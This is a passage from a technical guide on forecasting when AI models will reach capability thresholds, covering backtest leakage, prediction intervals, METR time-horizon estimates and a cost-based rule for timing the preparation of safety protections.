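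Epoch AI then checked whether the top-ranked curve depended on a few data points. It dropped one observation at a time, or a continuous 10% of the data in versions with daily data, and ranked the curves again. It also counted any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best-performing curves. Epoch AI describes the check as approximate rather than a formal statistical test. The check can reveal that a ranking depends on one unusual model, but not that it depends on something all the data share.

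The main conclusions also held under four ways of preparing the data. One used only models that set a record on release, and another used the main numbered releases from three developers. The other two turned the records into daily series, one of them by drawing a straight line between successive records so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

### Stability from one period to the next

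In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a relationship between compute and performance would still hold for later models, using models that had received further training after pretraining. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve in the logarithm of pretraining compute that 98% of the models' scores should fall below. They avoided fitting the curve to the best scores because a single odd model can set them. For example, one model with a billion parameters scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 36%.

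The researchers divided the models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others covering each quarter through March 2025. They fitted the curve to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next, which gave three fixed-window tests. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The clearest exception was MATH Level 5, a set of competition mathematics problems. In the earliest test, too many new models scored above the curve, and the score attainable with a given amount of compute kept rising. An instruction-following benchmark showed a weaker drift of the same kind.

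An error of two percentage points is substantial when the curve is meant to sit above 98% of models. If the share below the curve falls two points short, 4% of models beat it, twice as many as intended. The share can't exceed the target by more than two points, so only shortfalls are informative. The S-curve also improved only modestly on a naive baseline. Its average error in the share below the curve was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute.

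Zhang and colleagues tested each curve only within the range of compute that both periods covered. Their results therefore show whether the relationship lasts over time, not whether it extends to larger models, and a threshold forecast usually depends on both. Successive periods also shared many base models, which makes the next period easier to predict. For example, each of the four periods included between 113 and 197 models built on Llama 3 8B.

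They later compared the curves with about 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026, some from new families. The curves still lay above the best scores on most benchmarks, with mathematics again the main exception. The attainable score in mathematics had risen mostly at the high end of the compute range, where a developer would look for the first model to cross a threshold.

### Information from after the origin

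A backtest is realistic only if it uses no information from after the forecast origin. Forecasters call the use of later information data leakage. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that leakage can happen in rolling-origin evaluation itself and in preparatory steps such as smoothing and normalising the data.

Revised measurements can easily leak later information into a backtest. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2.3 hours, and a seven-month doubling time gave a forecast of 3.3 hours for Opus 4.5. In January 2026, METR's revised task suite raised the GPT-5 estimate to 3.6 hours. A backtest that starts from the revised figure predicts 5.1 hours for Opus 4.5, close to the 5.3 hours that METR measured on the same suite. The error falls from 0.7 doublings to less than 0.1, but nobody could have made that forecast in August 2025.

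Reported outcomes also change. According to Metavert, METR first reported a time horizon of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, before the correction in March 2026 reduced the estimate to about 12. A backtest therefore needs a rule for which version of the outcome to use.

The date a measurement was published matters as much as the model's release date. METR added GPT-5.2 to its time-horizon chart on 4 February 2026, although OpenAI had released the model in December 2025. A backtest dated 31 December that includes GPT-5.2's time horizon therefore uses a result METR had not yet published.

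Leakage can be harder to notice in a general ability score, because results from newer models can change the scores of older ones. Pimpale and colleagues guarded against this by calculating the principal component only from data available at each origin. When they tested how well the component predicts benchmark scores, they also excluded the target benchmark from its calculation. Epoch AI used METR's revised time horizons for every origin. That suits its question of whether progress sped up, but the resulting errors differ from those a forecaster would have made at the time.

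The choice of method can also leak later information into a forecast. If the March 2025 forecast uses a doubling time of 131 days instead of seven months, it predicts 4.2 hours for Opus 4.5 and 6.2 for Opus 4.6, and the misses fall to 0.3 and 0.9 doublings. But METR estimated the 131-day doubling time in January 2026 from data that included Opus 4.5.

Epoch AI's pair of lines has a similar advantage. Its test on the Epoch Capabilities Index starts in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, so no forecaster could then have fitted a separate line for reasoning models. The pair's success is good evidence that the trend changed, but not that anyone could have predicted the change. The line with an automatic bend is a fairer test of foresight because a forecaster could have applied the same rule at any date.

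To limit this problem, a forecaster can list the candidate methods before running the backtest and note when each one became available. The forecaster can also hold out the most recent period, choose a method on the earlier origins, and test only that method on the held-out period.

### Overlapping errors and breaks in trend

Rolling the origin forward produces many forecast errors, but they contain less information than the same number of independent errors. Suppose a forecaster makes a six-month forecast every month for a year. The January and February forecasts have five months in common, so a surprise in April affects both. If each month's surprise is independent and equally large on average, the correlation between neighbouring errors is 5/6. The twelve errors then provide about as much information about the average error as two or three independent ones. A forecaster who treats them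 as twelve independent tests will be far too confident in the result.

The seven misses in the METR example are all in the same direction, but they come from only two models, and the misses for those two aren't independent. The March forecast missed Opus 4.6 by 2 doublings, about 1.1 of which had already built up by the time Opus 4.5 came out. It is better to report the number of separate outcomes and the time they span alongside the number of errors. For statistical tests, the forecaster can use origins far enough apart that the forecasts don't overlap, or a method that allows for the correlation.

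A break in the trend creates a different problem, because the average error then mixes periods in which the method worked with periods in which it failed. Suppose an ability index rises by 6 points a year for two years and then by 14 points a year, roughly the rates Epoch AI found for models without and with reasoning. After a year at the faster rate, a straight line fitted to all three years has a slope of only about 8 points a year, and its forecast for six months ahead is 6.5 points too low. Without noise, a line fitted to only the last twelve months would have the right slope and no forecast error.

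If most origins fall before the break, the average error will look small even though the method is currently failing. Plotting each error against its origin shows the change. The forecaster can then report the errors since the break separately, though there may be very few of them. Errors from before the break still show what happens when a trend changes, which matters because another change could come before the next threshold.

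### The cost of splitting scarce data

Holding out models for testing leaves fewer for the fit, and frontier models are scarce. Ge and colleagues said they relied on in-sample error because they had few models. METR's revised series had only 11 record-setting models in January 2026. If the first fit needs five, at most six remain to predict one at a time, and fewer can test forecasts made six months ahead.

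Inoue and Kilian (2005), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, argue against splitting data in general, because it discards information and so gives the out-of-sample test less statistical power, meaning a lower chance of detecting a relationship that really exists. They use this to explain why economists had often found that one variable seemed to predict another within the sample but not outside it, a pattern that led many to dismiss the in-sample result as spurious. They conclude that in-sample results will typically be more credible.

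Suppose one curve has a 70% chance of predicting better than another in each independent test. With six tests, it must win all six for its lead to be significant at the 5% level, because a curve that was only equally good would win five or more 11% of the time. The better curve wins all six only 12% of the time, so the comparison would usually miss a real difference.

In the 2002 working paper, Inoue and Kilian also argue that rolling origins do not protect against data mining, the practice of trying many methods and reporting the best. Once the exercise is over, the researcher knows how every method performed "out of sample" and can go back and try more. In their view, in-sample and out-of-sample tests are equally reliable if both account for the search across methods. Their objection applies directly to backtests of AI forecasts, because the whole history is public before anyone starts.

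Inoue and Kilian's argument has less force against using backtests to measure forecast error. They ask whether a predictive relationship exists, and they distinguish this from choosing the better forecasting model, where a simplified, technically wrong model may be best. Nobody doubts that AI scores have risen over time, but a safety team needs to know how far off a nine-month forecast is likely to be. The working paper's mathematical results also assume that the predictors' statistical behaviour stays the same over time, which isn't true of release date, since it only increases.

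Greater in-sample power does not help distinguish curves that differ only beyond the data, as Moss's four curves for METR's time horizons do. A backtest has few observations, but each one measures the error of an actual extrapolation.

Splitting the data doesn't weaken the final forecast if the forecaster refits the chosen curve to all the data afterwards. Running the same procedure on several benchmarks provides more evidence, although benchmarks that share models are not independent. With only a few separate outcomes, a backtest can still show that a method's forecasts are consistently too low, as in the METR example, but it can't reliably rank two methods whose errors are close.

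## Prediction intervals and tests of their coverage

A prediction interval gives a range for the next result. Forecasters can test such intervals by their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. Sound 80% intervals contain about 80% of outcomes. For capability thresholds, the upper end matters most, because a developer can be led to delay its preparations if the interval wrongly ends below the threshold.

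### What an interval must include

Five kinds of error can separate a forecast from the result:

- Measurement error comes from testing a model on a limited number of tasks and runs. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra quotes, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings. At a doubling time of 131 days, that is about 16 months of progress.
- Parameter error is uncertainty about the fitted constants, such as the slope.
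- Spread between models remains even if the curve is right, because two models with the same compute or release date rarely have the same ability. Repeat runs can differ too. In the Muennighoff set of language-model runs, Bryant and Liu found 18 set-ups with more than one run. The loss typically varied by only 0.027 within a set-up, but in three of them it varied by 0.17 to 0.36, about as much as the best formulas' errors on held-out runs.
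- The functional form may be wrong, so that the curve drifts away from the results as the forecast distance grows.
- The trend may change after the forecast origin, as it did when reasoning models arrived.

Suppose a forecaster predicts a time horizon one year ahead and assigns the first four errors standard deviations of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 doublings. If the errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is about 1 doubling, and the 95% interval extends 2 doublings, or a factor of 4, in each direction. An interval based on parameter error alone extends only 0.8 doublings in each direction and would contain the result about 56% of the time.

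The scatter of measured points around a curve combines measurement error with real differences between models. A forecaster who estimates the spread from that scatter and then adds METR's error bars counts the measurement error twice. The forecaster needs to add only the measurement error common to all the models, because the scatter doesn't show it.

The usual methods differ in which errors they include:

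| Method | Measurement error | Parameter error | Spread between models | Functional form | Trend change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap: refit resampled data | Only its effect on the curve | Yes | Only its effect on the curve | No | No |
| Bayesian fit: simulate results from plausible constants | If modelled | Yes | If modelled | No, with a single curve | If modelled |
| Averaging over several curves | As in each fit | As in each fit | As in each fit | Among the chosen curves | If a chosen curve has one |
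| Quantile prediction: fit the ends of the range directly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | If past data contain similar changes |
| Conformal prediction: use errors on held-out results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If past errors include similar changes |

The entries for the last two methods assume that new results resemble the ones used to set the interval.

### Refitting resampled data

The bootstrap, which Besiroglu and colleagues applied to the Chinchilla runs, refits the curve to many random resamples of the same models. The 95% interval for a forecast is the range that contains the middle 95% of the refitted curves' predictions.

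The same method gives an interval for a single model's time horizon if the forecaster resamples the tasks. It is important to resample whole families of similar tasks, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) does with METR's public data, because results within a family tend to be correlated. Repeat runs on one task are even more strongly correlated. Fithian and Nguyen calculated that if runs were independent, an AI's repeat runs on a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time, but the actual figure was 83%. A bootstrap that treats every run as independent therefore gives an interval that is too narrow.

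Even with the right resampling, the bootstrap leaves out any error that every refit shares, and that error can be large. In one experiment, Bryant and Liu trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, fitted the Chinchilla formula to the runs that used less compute and predicted the loss of those that used the most. The typical error was 0.331 in the logarithm of the loss, or roughly a third of the loss. Across 200 bootstrap refits, 95% of the errors lay between 0.328 and 0.334. The refits were almost equally wrong because the formula can't represent overfitting, which was strong in these runs.

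A forecaster can turn the bootstrap into a rough prediction interval by adding a randomly chosen residual, the gap between a fitted point and the curve, to each refit's forecast. The interval then includes the scatter of individual models around the curve. But the residuals come from the data used to fit the curve, so they don't measure how far off a wrong curve will be beyond that data.

The wrong functional form can also affect the measurements themselves. When Fithian and Nguyen replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, the estimates for some AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes moved outside METR's 95% intervals. Those intervals accounted for the choice of tasks but not the choice of curve.

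### Simulating results from a fitted model

A Bayesian fit begins with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the forecaster thinks about the constants before using the data. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Write down how probable the observed scores would be for any given set of constants.
2. Combine this with the prior to get the posterior, which gives more probability to constants that explain the data well.
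3. Draw thousands of sets of constants from the posterior, and simulate a new model's score from each, including its difference from the curve and the measurement noise.
4. Take the middle 95% of the simulated scores.

If the forecaster only reads the curve's height at the third step, the result is again an interval for the curve.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, used a closely related method. Their data covered 12 benchmarks and 285 models from 170 families. They assumed that each model has four underlying skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, which depend on its size, its amount of training text and a starting level shared by its whole family. To build an interval, they repeatedly drew the constants from their estimated distribution, drew the family's starting level from its posterior, and simulated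 a benchmark score.

The researchers tested 95% intervals on larger models from families whose smaller models stayed in the fit. The held-out models included Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and Gemma 2 9B, along with some of their chat versions. The text lists ten held-out models, but the caption of the results chart gives eleven. The researchers made a separate fit for each family and left out every model derived from the test model, which keeps near copies out of the data.

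Cai and colleagues report that nearly all the intervals contained the observed score, but they don't give a percentage. Ten models and 12 benchmarks give at most 120 results, of which correct 95% intervals would miss about six. "Nearly all" is therefore consistent with correct intervals and with intervals that are wider than necessary. The test also seems to have left large models from other families in each fit, so it shows whether the method works for the next size in a known family, not for a model larger than any yet measured.

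Most benchmarks had narrow prediction intervals, but GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, had wide ones. Model size predicts scores on both poorly. The researchers found that the width came mainly from the scatter of scores around the curve rather than from uncertainty about the curve's constants, so adding more models would narrow the intervals only a little. Their method assumes that size and training text have the same effect on skills in every model family, so the intervals don't include the error that arises if the effect differs.

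Bayesian intervals depend on what the forecaster chooses to model. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, assuming a straight-line trend. The 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months ignores uncertainty in the human task times. A statistician who works with METR commented that Moss's method also doesn't separate real differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length from errors in the human times, many of which are guesses.

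This choice greatly affects the time horizon at 80% success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a horizon of 0.8 minutes on a randomly chosen task, while METR had reported about 15 minutes. The statistician's own Bayesian analysis handled guessed and measured times separately, and its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice METR's. METR's estimates also have a weakness, because its curve has only two constants. As METR explains, better results on very long tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon. An interval from just one of the analyses would not include any of these differences.

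### Averaging over several curves

A forecaster who can't choose between functional forms can combine them by fitting each curve, simulating results from it, weighting it by how likely it is to be right, and taking an interval from the pooled simulations.

Pooling several curves widens the 95% interval for Moss's forecast of when the time horizon will reach one month. The interval for the straight line alone is 14 months wide, from March 2028 to May 2029. If the straight line, the quadratic and the power law get equal weight, and bell curves approximate their distributions, the pooled interval is 23 months wide, from about March 2027 to February 2029. If the S-curve also gets a quarter of the weight, the interval has no upper end, because in almost a quarter of the simulations the horizon never reaches one month.

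The weights therefore need a justification. One common formula makes each weight proportional to the exponential of the curve's predictive score. Moss's scores differ by up to about 6 points, so this formula could give the best curve about 400 times the weight of the worst. But those scores can't show which curve will extrapolate best. Errors from backtests at the same distance as the forecast are a better basis. If there are too few backtests, the forecaster can state the weights as a judgement and show how the interval changes with other weights.

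Averaging can also allow for a change in trend. Suppose the Epoch Capabilities Index is rising by 14 points a year and the forecast for next year has a standard deviation of 3 points, which gives a 90% interval of about ±5 points. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the yearly rise will change by 8 points, as it did in 2024, with a speed-up and a slowdown equally likely. The interval widens to about ±8 points. The 20% is a judgement about AI research that can't be estimated from the earlier scores alone.

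### Predicting the quantiles directly

A quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes falls. Instead of estimating a central curve and then adding a width, a forecaster can fit the 10% and 90% quantiles directly and use them as the ends of an 80% interval. The fit minimises the pinball loss. For a predicted quantile q at level τ and an outcome y, this is:

loss = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

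Suppose the predicted 90% quantile for a benchmark score is 70%. If the model scores 75%, the loss is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If it scores 65%, the loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The loss is nine times as large for an outcome above the quantile as for one equally far below, so the average loss is lowest when one outcome in ten lies above the quantile.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* applies this idea with a neural network called NeuNeu, which forecasts a language model's accuracy later in its own training run. Hu, Pan and colleagues trained it on 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each scored on 66 tasks. NeuNeu predicts five quantiles of a later accuracy from the accuracies so far, the compute used between them, and the probabilities that the language model gives to a long sample of text.

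The holdout included runs from a different random starting point, runs on a text dataset that the training data excluded, and runs from two other model families, Pythia (up to 12 billion parameters) and OLMo-Hybrid (a different architecture). In another test, the researchers also withheld 13 of the 66 tasks. NeuNeu received accuracies from the first 20% of each held-out run and predicted those for the remaining 80%.

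NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that convert loss to accuracy, even though the researchers gave the curves the true later loss instead of a predicted one. NeuNeu's 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the outcomes, and those of a version without the text probabilities contained 74.6%. Both figures are close to 80% for a test that included unfamiliar models.

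The overall figure may hide differences between tasks. NeuNeu's average error was about 0.5 points on HellaSwag and 5.3 on BoolQ. Intervals that contained 95% of the outcomes on half the tasks and 60% on the other half would have an overall coverage of 77.5%, which would badly mislead a forecaster interested in the second half. The forecasts were also short-range, reaching at most five times the compute already used in each run. NeuNeu also used the same model's early scores, which don't exist for a model whose training hasn't begun.

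### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from errors on results not used in the fit. Suppose nine past forecasts missed by 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 percentage points. If the next error is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten, it has at least an 80% chance of being no larger than the eighth of these, 6 points. A forecast of 60% then has an 80% interval of 54% to 66%. A 90% interval uses the largest error and runs from 51% to 69%. A 95% interval would require the tenth-smallest error, and there are only nine (see the section on validation when few or no models have reached the threshold).

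With n past errors in increasing order of size and an allowed miss rate α, the interval's half-width is the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method does not assume that the errors are normally distributed or that the scaling law is correct, but a poor scaling law produces large errors and therefore a wide interval.

It does need exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the past errors and the new one is equally probable. Errors on a random holdout aren't exchangeable with the error of a forecast beyond the range of the data. On the Farseer runs, for instance, the Chinchilla formula's error on a random holdout would be close to its in-sample error of 0.009, but its error on the largest runs was 0.022. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval based on 0.009 would contain only about half of the largest runs.

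Bryant and Liu therefore take their calibration errors along the direction in which they want to extrapolate. For a forecast at higher compute, their procedure is:

1. Sort the runs by compute, and fit the formula to the lowest 40%.
2. Predict every run above the cut, and record the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual loss.
3. Move the cut up by 5% of the runs and repeat, with the last cut at 85%.
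4. Collect all the errors and find the values that leave 5% of them outside at each end.
5. Apply these two values to the new forecast to get a 90% interval.

The two ends can lie at different distances from the central forecast. If the predicted loss is 2.50 and the two values are −0.01 and 0.03, the interval runs from 2.43 to 2.53. It extends further below the forecast because the formula has more often predicted too high a loss than too low. This asymmetry is useful for forecasts of time horizons, since every forecast in the METR backtest was too low and most of such an interval would lie above the central forecast.

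With 100 runs, the procedure yields 375 errors, but they come from only 60 different runs, and the largest runs appear up to ten times each. The procedure also pools errors from short and long forecast distances, so a forecast just beyond the data gets an interval of the same percentage width as one far beyond it. With enough data, a forecaster can use only the errors from distances similar to the real forecast's.

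Bryant and Liu added these intervals because their own formula, which predicted best in 16 of 18 tests, lost to other formulas in the other two. For every formula they compared, the bands were wider on a set of children's-story models that was hard to predict, as they should be. But Bryant and Liu show the 90% bands without reporting what share of held-out runs fell inside them, so their charts illustrate the method without measuring its coverage.

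Sorting by compute or date makes the past errors more relevant, but it doesn't guarantee exchangeability, because those errors may not reflect any change like the arrival of reasoning models.

### Uncertain human times

Error in the human task times adds to the error in time horizons. METR usually takes the average time of the people who completed a task and treats it as exact. Fithian and Nguyen report that people typically made about four attempts per task, but for 29% of tasks METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate. According to METR (2026), only five of the 31 tasks that would take people eight hours or more had measured times.

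The statistician who commented on Moss's analysis recalled hearing that, on some tasks with both an expert estimate and a measured average, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of 3 of the average. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 95% interval for one such estimate runs from about one-thirteenth of the estimate to 13 times the estimate.

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty from the task times through to the models' horizons and the doubling time. The analysis allowed for the small number of human attempts and for tasks that nobody had completed. The confidence intervals for time horizons became 14% wider. An interval that had extended by a factor of 2 in each direction would now extend by a factor of about 2.2.

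That increase is small because independent errors in many task times partly cancel, but errors shared by all the tasks don't. The possible 2.3-fold shift from a shared error, mentioned earlier, equals about five months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, or about seven to ten weeks of progress.

The doubling time barely moved, because it depends on ratios between horizons. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thought, every model's horizon doubles and the slope of the trend stays the same. The slope would change only if the error grew or shrank with task length. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the others, and true horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

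A forecast interval has to include the shared error if the threshold refers to tasks that would really take a typical professional a month. The interval can leave it out if the forecast will be settled by METR's estimate on the same tasks and with the same human times, because the error then affects both the fitted data and the outcome and largely cancels out.

Adding tasks can reduce the independent part of the measurement error. When METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The interval for Opus 4.6 shows that much of this gain was lost as models improved. Kinniment and colleagues warned in November 2026 that capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

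### Judging intervals by coverage, width and score

Coverage alone can't show whether an interval is useful. A forecaster who always predicts that a benchmark score will lie between 0% and 100% is never wrong, but the forecast doesn't help a developer decide whether a model might cross a threshold of 65%. Worthless intervals can even have exactly the intended coverage. If a forecaster gives a range of 0% to 100% in eight cases out of ten and an impossible range in the other two, the 80% intervals will have 80% coverage.

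Width has the opposite weakness, because the narrowest interval is a single point, which almost always misses. A proper scoring rule combines coverage and width, and gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. The pinball loss is one such rule for quantiles. For an 80% interval, the losses at the two ends add up to a tenth of the interval's width plus any distance by which the outcome falls outside it.

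Suppose three forecasters each predict ten benchmark scores with a central forecast of 50%. The actual scores differ from 50% by −8, −5, −3, −2, 0, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 12 points. Their 80% intervals perform as follows:

| Interval | Coverage | Width | Average distance outside | Average pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% to 52% | 30% | 4 points | 2.7 points | 0.4 + 2.7 = 3.1 |
| 43% to 57% | 80% | 14 points | 0.6 points | 1.4 + 0.6 = 2.0 |
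| 0% to 100% | 100% | 100 points | 0 points | 10.0 + 0 = 10.0 |

The middle interval has the lowest loss, the narrow one comes second despite its poor coverage, and the widest has by far the highest loss even though it never misses. A forecaster should therefore report all three measures. For a safety decision, it also helps to report misses above and below the interval separately, because an interval can have 80% coverage and still give too little warning of a threshold if all its misses are above its upper end.

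Proper scoring rules can rank methods differently because they give different weights to different parts of the range. For a yes-or-no outcome, every proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of simple scores, one for each probability level, so a method that does better at every level scores better under any proper rule. Fithian and Nguyen plotted these simple scores for forecasts of whether an AI will complete a task, comparing their flexible curves with the straight-line version. The flexible curves came close to doing better at every level above 40%, which includes the 50% and 80% levels used for time horizons.

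Measurement error can also make well-calibrated intervals look too narrow. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about a model's true horizon has a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings, and measurement adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.6. An 80% interval for the true horizon would contain only about 70% of the measured values. The forecaster should either widen the interval to include the measurement error or test it against a more precise measure.

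## From a fitted curve to a crossing date and a safety trigger

To decide when to start work on stronger protections, a developer needs more than an interval for next year's score. It needs to know how soon a model might reach the threshold, and how bad it would be to start too late or too early. The simulations that give an interval for scores can also give a distribution of crossing dates, and the developer can use a simple rule to get a starting date from that distribution.

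### From scores to dates

The calculation builds on the simulated scores from the previous section:

1. Simulate one future path, month by month, for the curve and the individual models around it.
2. Record the first month in which a model reaches the threshold. If no model reaches it before the simulation ends, record "not reached".
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and calculate the share of all simulations that have crossed by each month.

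Simulations that never cross the threshold have to stay in the total. Suppose that 30 of 100 simulations cross within a year and 25 never cross. The chance of a crossing within a year is 30%, but a forecaster who dropped the 25 would report 40%. An average crossing date makes no sense when some simulations never cross. It is better to report the dates by which 10%, 50% and 90% of all simulations have crossed, and to write "not reached" where there is no such date.

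If scores only rise, the chance of a crossing by a given date equals the chance that the score on that date is at or above the threshold. A forecaster can therefore read crossing dates from a chart of score intervals. The chance of a crossing reaches 10% when the upper end of the 80% interval reaches the threshold, and 90% when the lower end reaches it, if it ever does.

This shortcut works for one model at a time, but the first model to reach a threshold sets the crossing date. Suppose the curve is half a doubling below the threshold and individual models scatter around it with a standard deviation of half a doubling. One new model has a 16% chance of crossing, but the chance that at least one of three models crosses is about 40% if their scatter is independent. The simulation should therefore include as many frontier models as developers are likely to release.

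Forecast crossing dates are usually skewed late, because the time to crossing is the remaining distance to the threshold divided by the rate of progress. If the threshold is five doublings away and the time horizon doubles three times a year, the crossing is 20 months off. At four doublings a year it would come five months sooner, and at two a year it would come ten months later. A curve that levels off near the threshold skews the dates even later, because a small change in its ceiling can determine whether it crosses at all.

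For a straight line, a formula can replace the simulation:

P(crossed by t) = Φ((r·t − D) / √(σ_D² + σ_r²·t²))

Here D is the distance to the threshold in doublings, r is the growth in doublings per year, and t is the time in years. σ_D and σ_r are the standard errors of D and r, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations. The formula treats the two errors as independent and leaves out the scatter of individual models. As t grows, the probability approaches Φ(r/σ_r) rather than 1. If the estimated growth is one standard error above zero, the probability never passes 84%, because there is a 16% chance that true growth is negative.

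### Turning compute into a date

A curve fitted to training compute predicts how much compute a model will need to cross the threshold. To get a date, the forecaster must also predict when someone will use that much. Suppose the curve reaches the threshold at 30 times the compute of the largest run so far. The crossing is 3.1 years away if the compute of the largest run grows threefold each year, and 2.1 years away if it grows fivefold.

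The forecaster also has to allow for better training methods, which reduce the compute needed for a given ability. In an example from a footnote in Anthropic's policy, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, so "effective" compute grows ninefold. If that growth takes a year, a threshold that today's methods would reach with 30 times today's compute is about 1.5 years away, half the time it would take if only compute grew.

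To combine the two forecasts, the forecaster draws a crossing point from the first and a growth path from the second, and records when the path reaches that point. The two draws may not be independent, because a developer that expects its next run to cross a threshold might postpone the run, or hurry it if it sees a commercial advantage.

### When might the time horizon reach one month?

Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, and METR estimated its time horizon at 320 minutes. One working month is 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, which is 31 times as long:

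log₂(10,020 / 320) ≈ 5.0 doublings

At METR's doubling time of 131 days, five doublings take about 650 days, so the crossing date is early September 2027. The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives dates from May 2027 to February 2028.

The starting value is uncertain too, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. From 729 minutes, the threshold is 3.8 doublings away, and from 170 minutes it is 5.9 doublings away. The highest start with the fastest growth gives January 2027, and the lowest start with the slowest growth gives late June 2028:

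| Starting time horizon | 107 days per doubling | 131 days | 161 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 729 minutes | January 2027 | April 2027 | July 2027 |
| 320 minutes | May 2027 | September 2027 | February 2028 |
| 170 minutes | August 2027 | January 2028 | June 2028 |

The formula above gives a 95% interval of March 2027 to April 2028 when the standard errors are estimated from the widths of METR's intervals. The early end is about five and a half months before the central date, and the late end is seven and a half months after. The corners of the table are not a formal interval. If the two errors were independent, the chance that both fell beyond their extreme values on the early side would be about 1 in 1,600.

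However, the two errors are probably not independent. METR measured the models on many of the same tasks, and tasks that overstate the newest models' ability would raise both the starting value and the slope. Both effects make the forecast date earlier, so the true interval is wider than the formula gives. It should be wider still to allow for scatter among individual models, a change in the trend or a curve of a different shape, any of which could move the date by more than the error in the slope does.

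The crossing date depends as much on the curve's starting level as on its slope. Moss's straight-line fit has almost the same doubling time, 4.3 months, but its central date for a one-month horizon is September 2028, a year later, so most of the gap must come from the estimated horizons of today's models or from how many working hours count as a month. A year of growth at this rate is about 2.8 doublings, or a factor of seven. Any date for a "one-month" horizon should therefore come with the starting value and the number of working hours in the month.

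### When to start preparing

Suppose the protections take nine months to prepare. If they are ready before the crossing, the developer has spent money and staff time sooner than it needed to. Early protections can also have running costs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead. If the protections are ready after the crossing, the developer either holds the model back or runs it without adequate protection.

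Let E be the cost of each month that the protections are ready too early, and L the cost of each month that they are late. Let F be the probability that the crossing comes before the planned ready date. Moving the ready date one month later costs an extra L if the crossing has already happened and saves E if it hasn't. A delay is therefore worthwhile as long as F × L is less than (1 − F) × E. The best ready date is the one at which they are equal:

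F = E / (E + L)

If each month the protections are late is nine times as bad as each month they are early, F is 1/10. The protections should then be ready by the date when the cumulative chance of a crossing reaches 10%, and work should start nine months earlier. These weights work like the unequal penalties in the pinball loss.

In the time-horizon example, with one month as the threshold and only the errors in the starting value and slope, the rule gives these dates:

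| Cost of a late month relative to an early one | Quantile | Ready by | Start work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Early September 2027 | December 2026 |
| 4 times | 20% | Late June 2027 | September 2026 |
| 9 times | 10% | Mid-May 2027 | August 2026 |
| 19 times | 5% | Mid-April 2027 | July 2026 |

A developer that planned around the central forecast would have started in December 2026, with an even chance of being late. If it considered being late nine times as bad as being early, it would have started in August instead.

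The same rule works as a standing trigger. The developer updates the forecast every month and begins when the chance of a crossing within the next nine months reaches 10%. This is better than a fixed date because a surprisingly strong model automatically brings the start forward.

Because preparation times are also uncertain, the forecaster can subtract a simulated preparation time from each simulated crossing date to get a distribution of latest safe starting dates. If the nine-month preparation time has a standard deviation of two months, the 10% point of that distribution is about three weeks earlier than in the table.

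The rule assumes that the harm grows steadily with each late month, which fits a developer that loses revenue while it holds a model back until the protections are ready. It fits less well if a single day of unprotected use could be disastrous. If being late instead does a fixed amount of harm K, however long the delay, the developer should be ready when the chance of a crossing in the next month, given none so far, reaches E/K. If K is 50 times the loss from being ready a month early, that chance is 2%, and the ready date in the example moves to mid-March 2027.

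The cost ratio is a judgement about harm, so it can't be estimated from benchmark data. The developer bears most of the burden of early protections, while other people bear much of the harm from late ones. A developer that counts only its own losses will choose too high a quantile and start protections too late, which is a reason for a regulator to help set the ratio.

### A safety margin from past errors

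The dates in the table are only as reliable as the distribution they come from. Backtests show how much to widen that distribution. It helps to express each backtest error as the time between the forecast date for reaching a given level and the date a model reached it.

In the METR backtest described earlier, the misses of 0.7 to 2.0 doublings put the models 5 to 14 months ahead of the seven-month doubling trend. In three of the seven cases the gap was more than nine months, so a developer that started preparing nine months before the forecast date would have started after the crossing. The seven errors come from only two separate outcomes, too few to estimate a 10% quantile, but they show that a margin of a month or two would have been far too small for that method.

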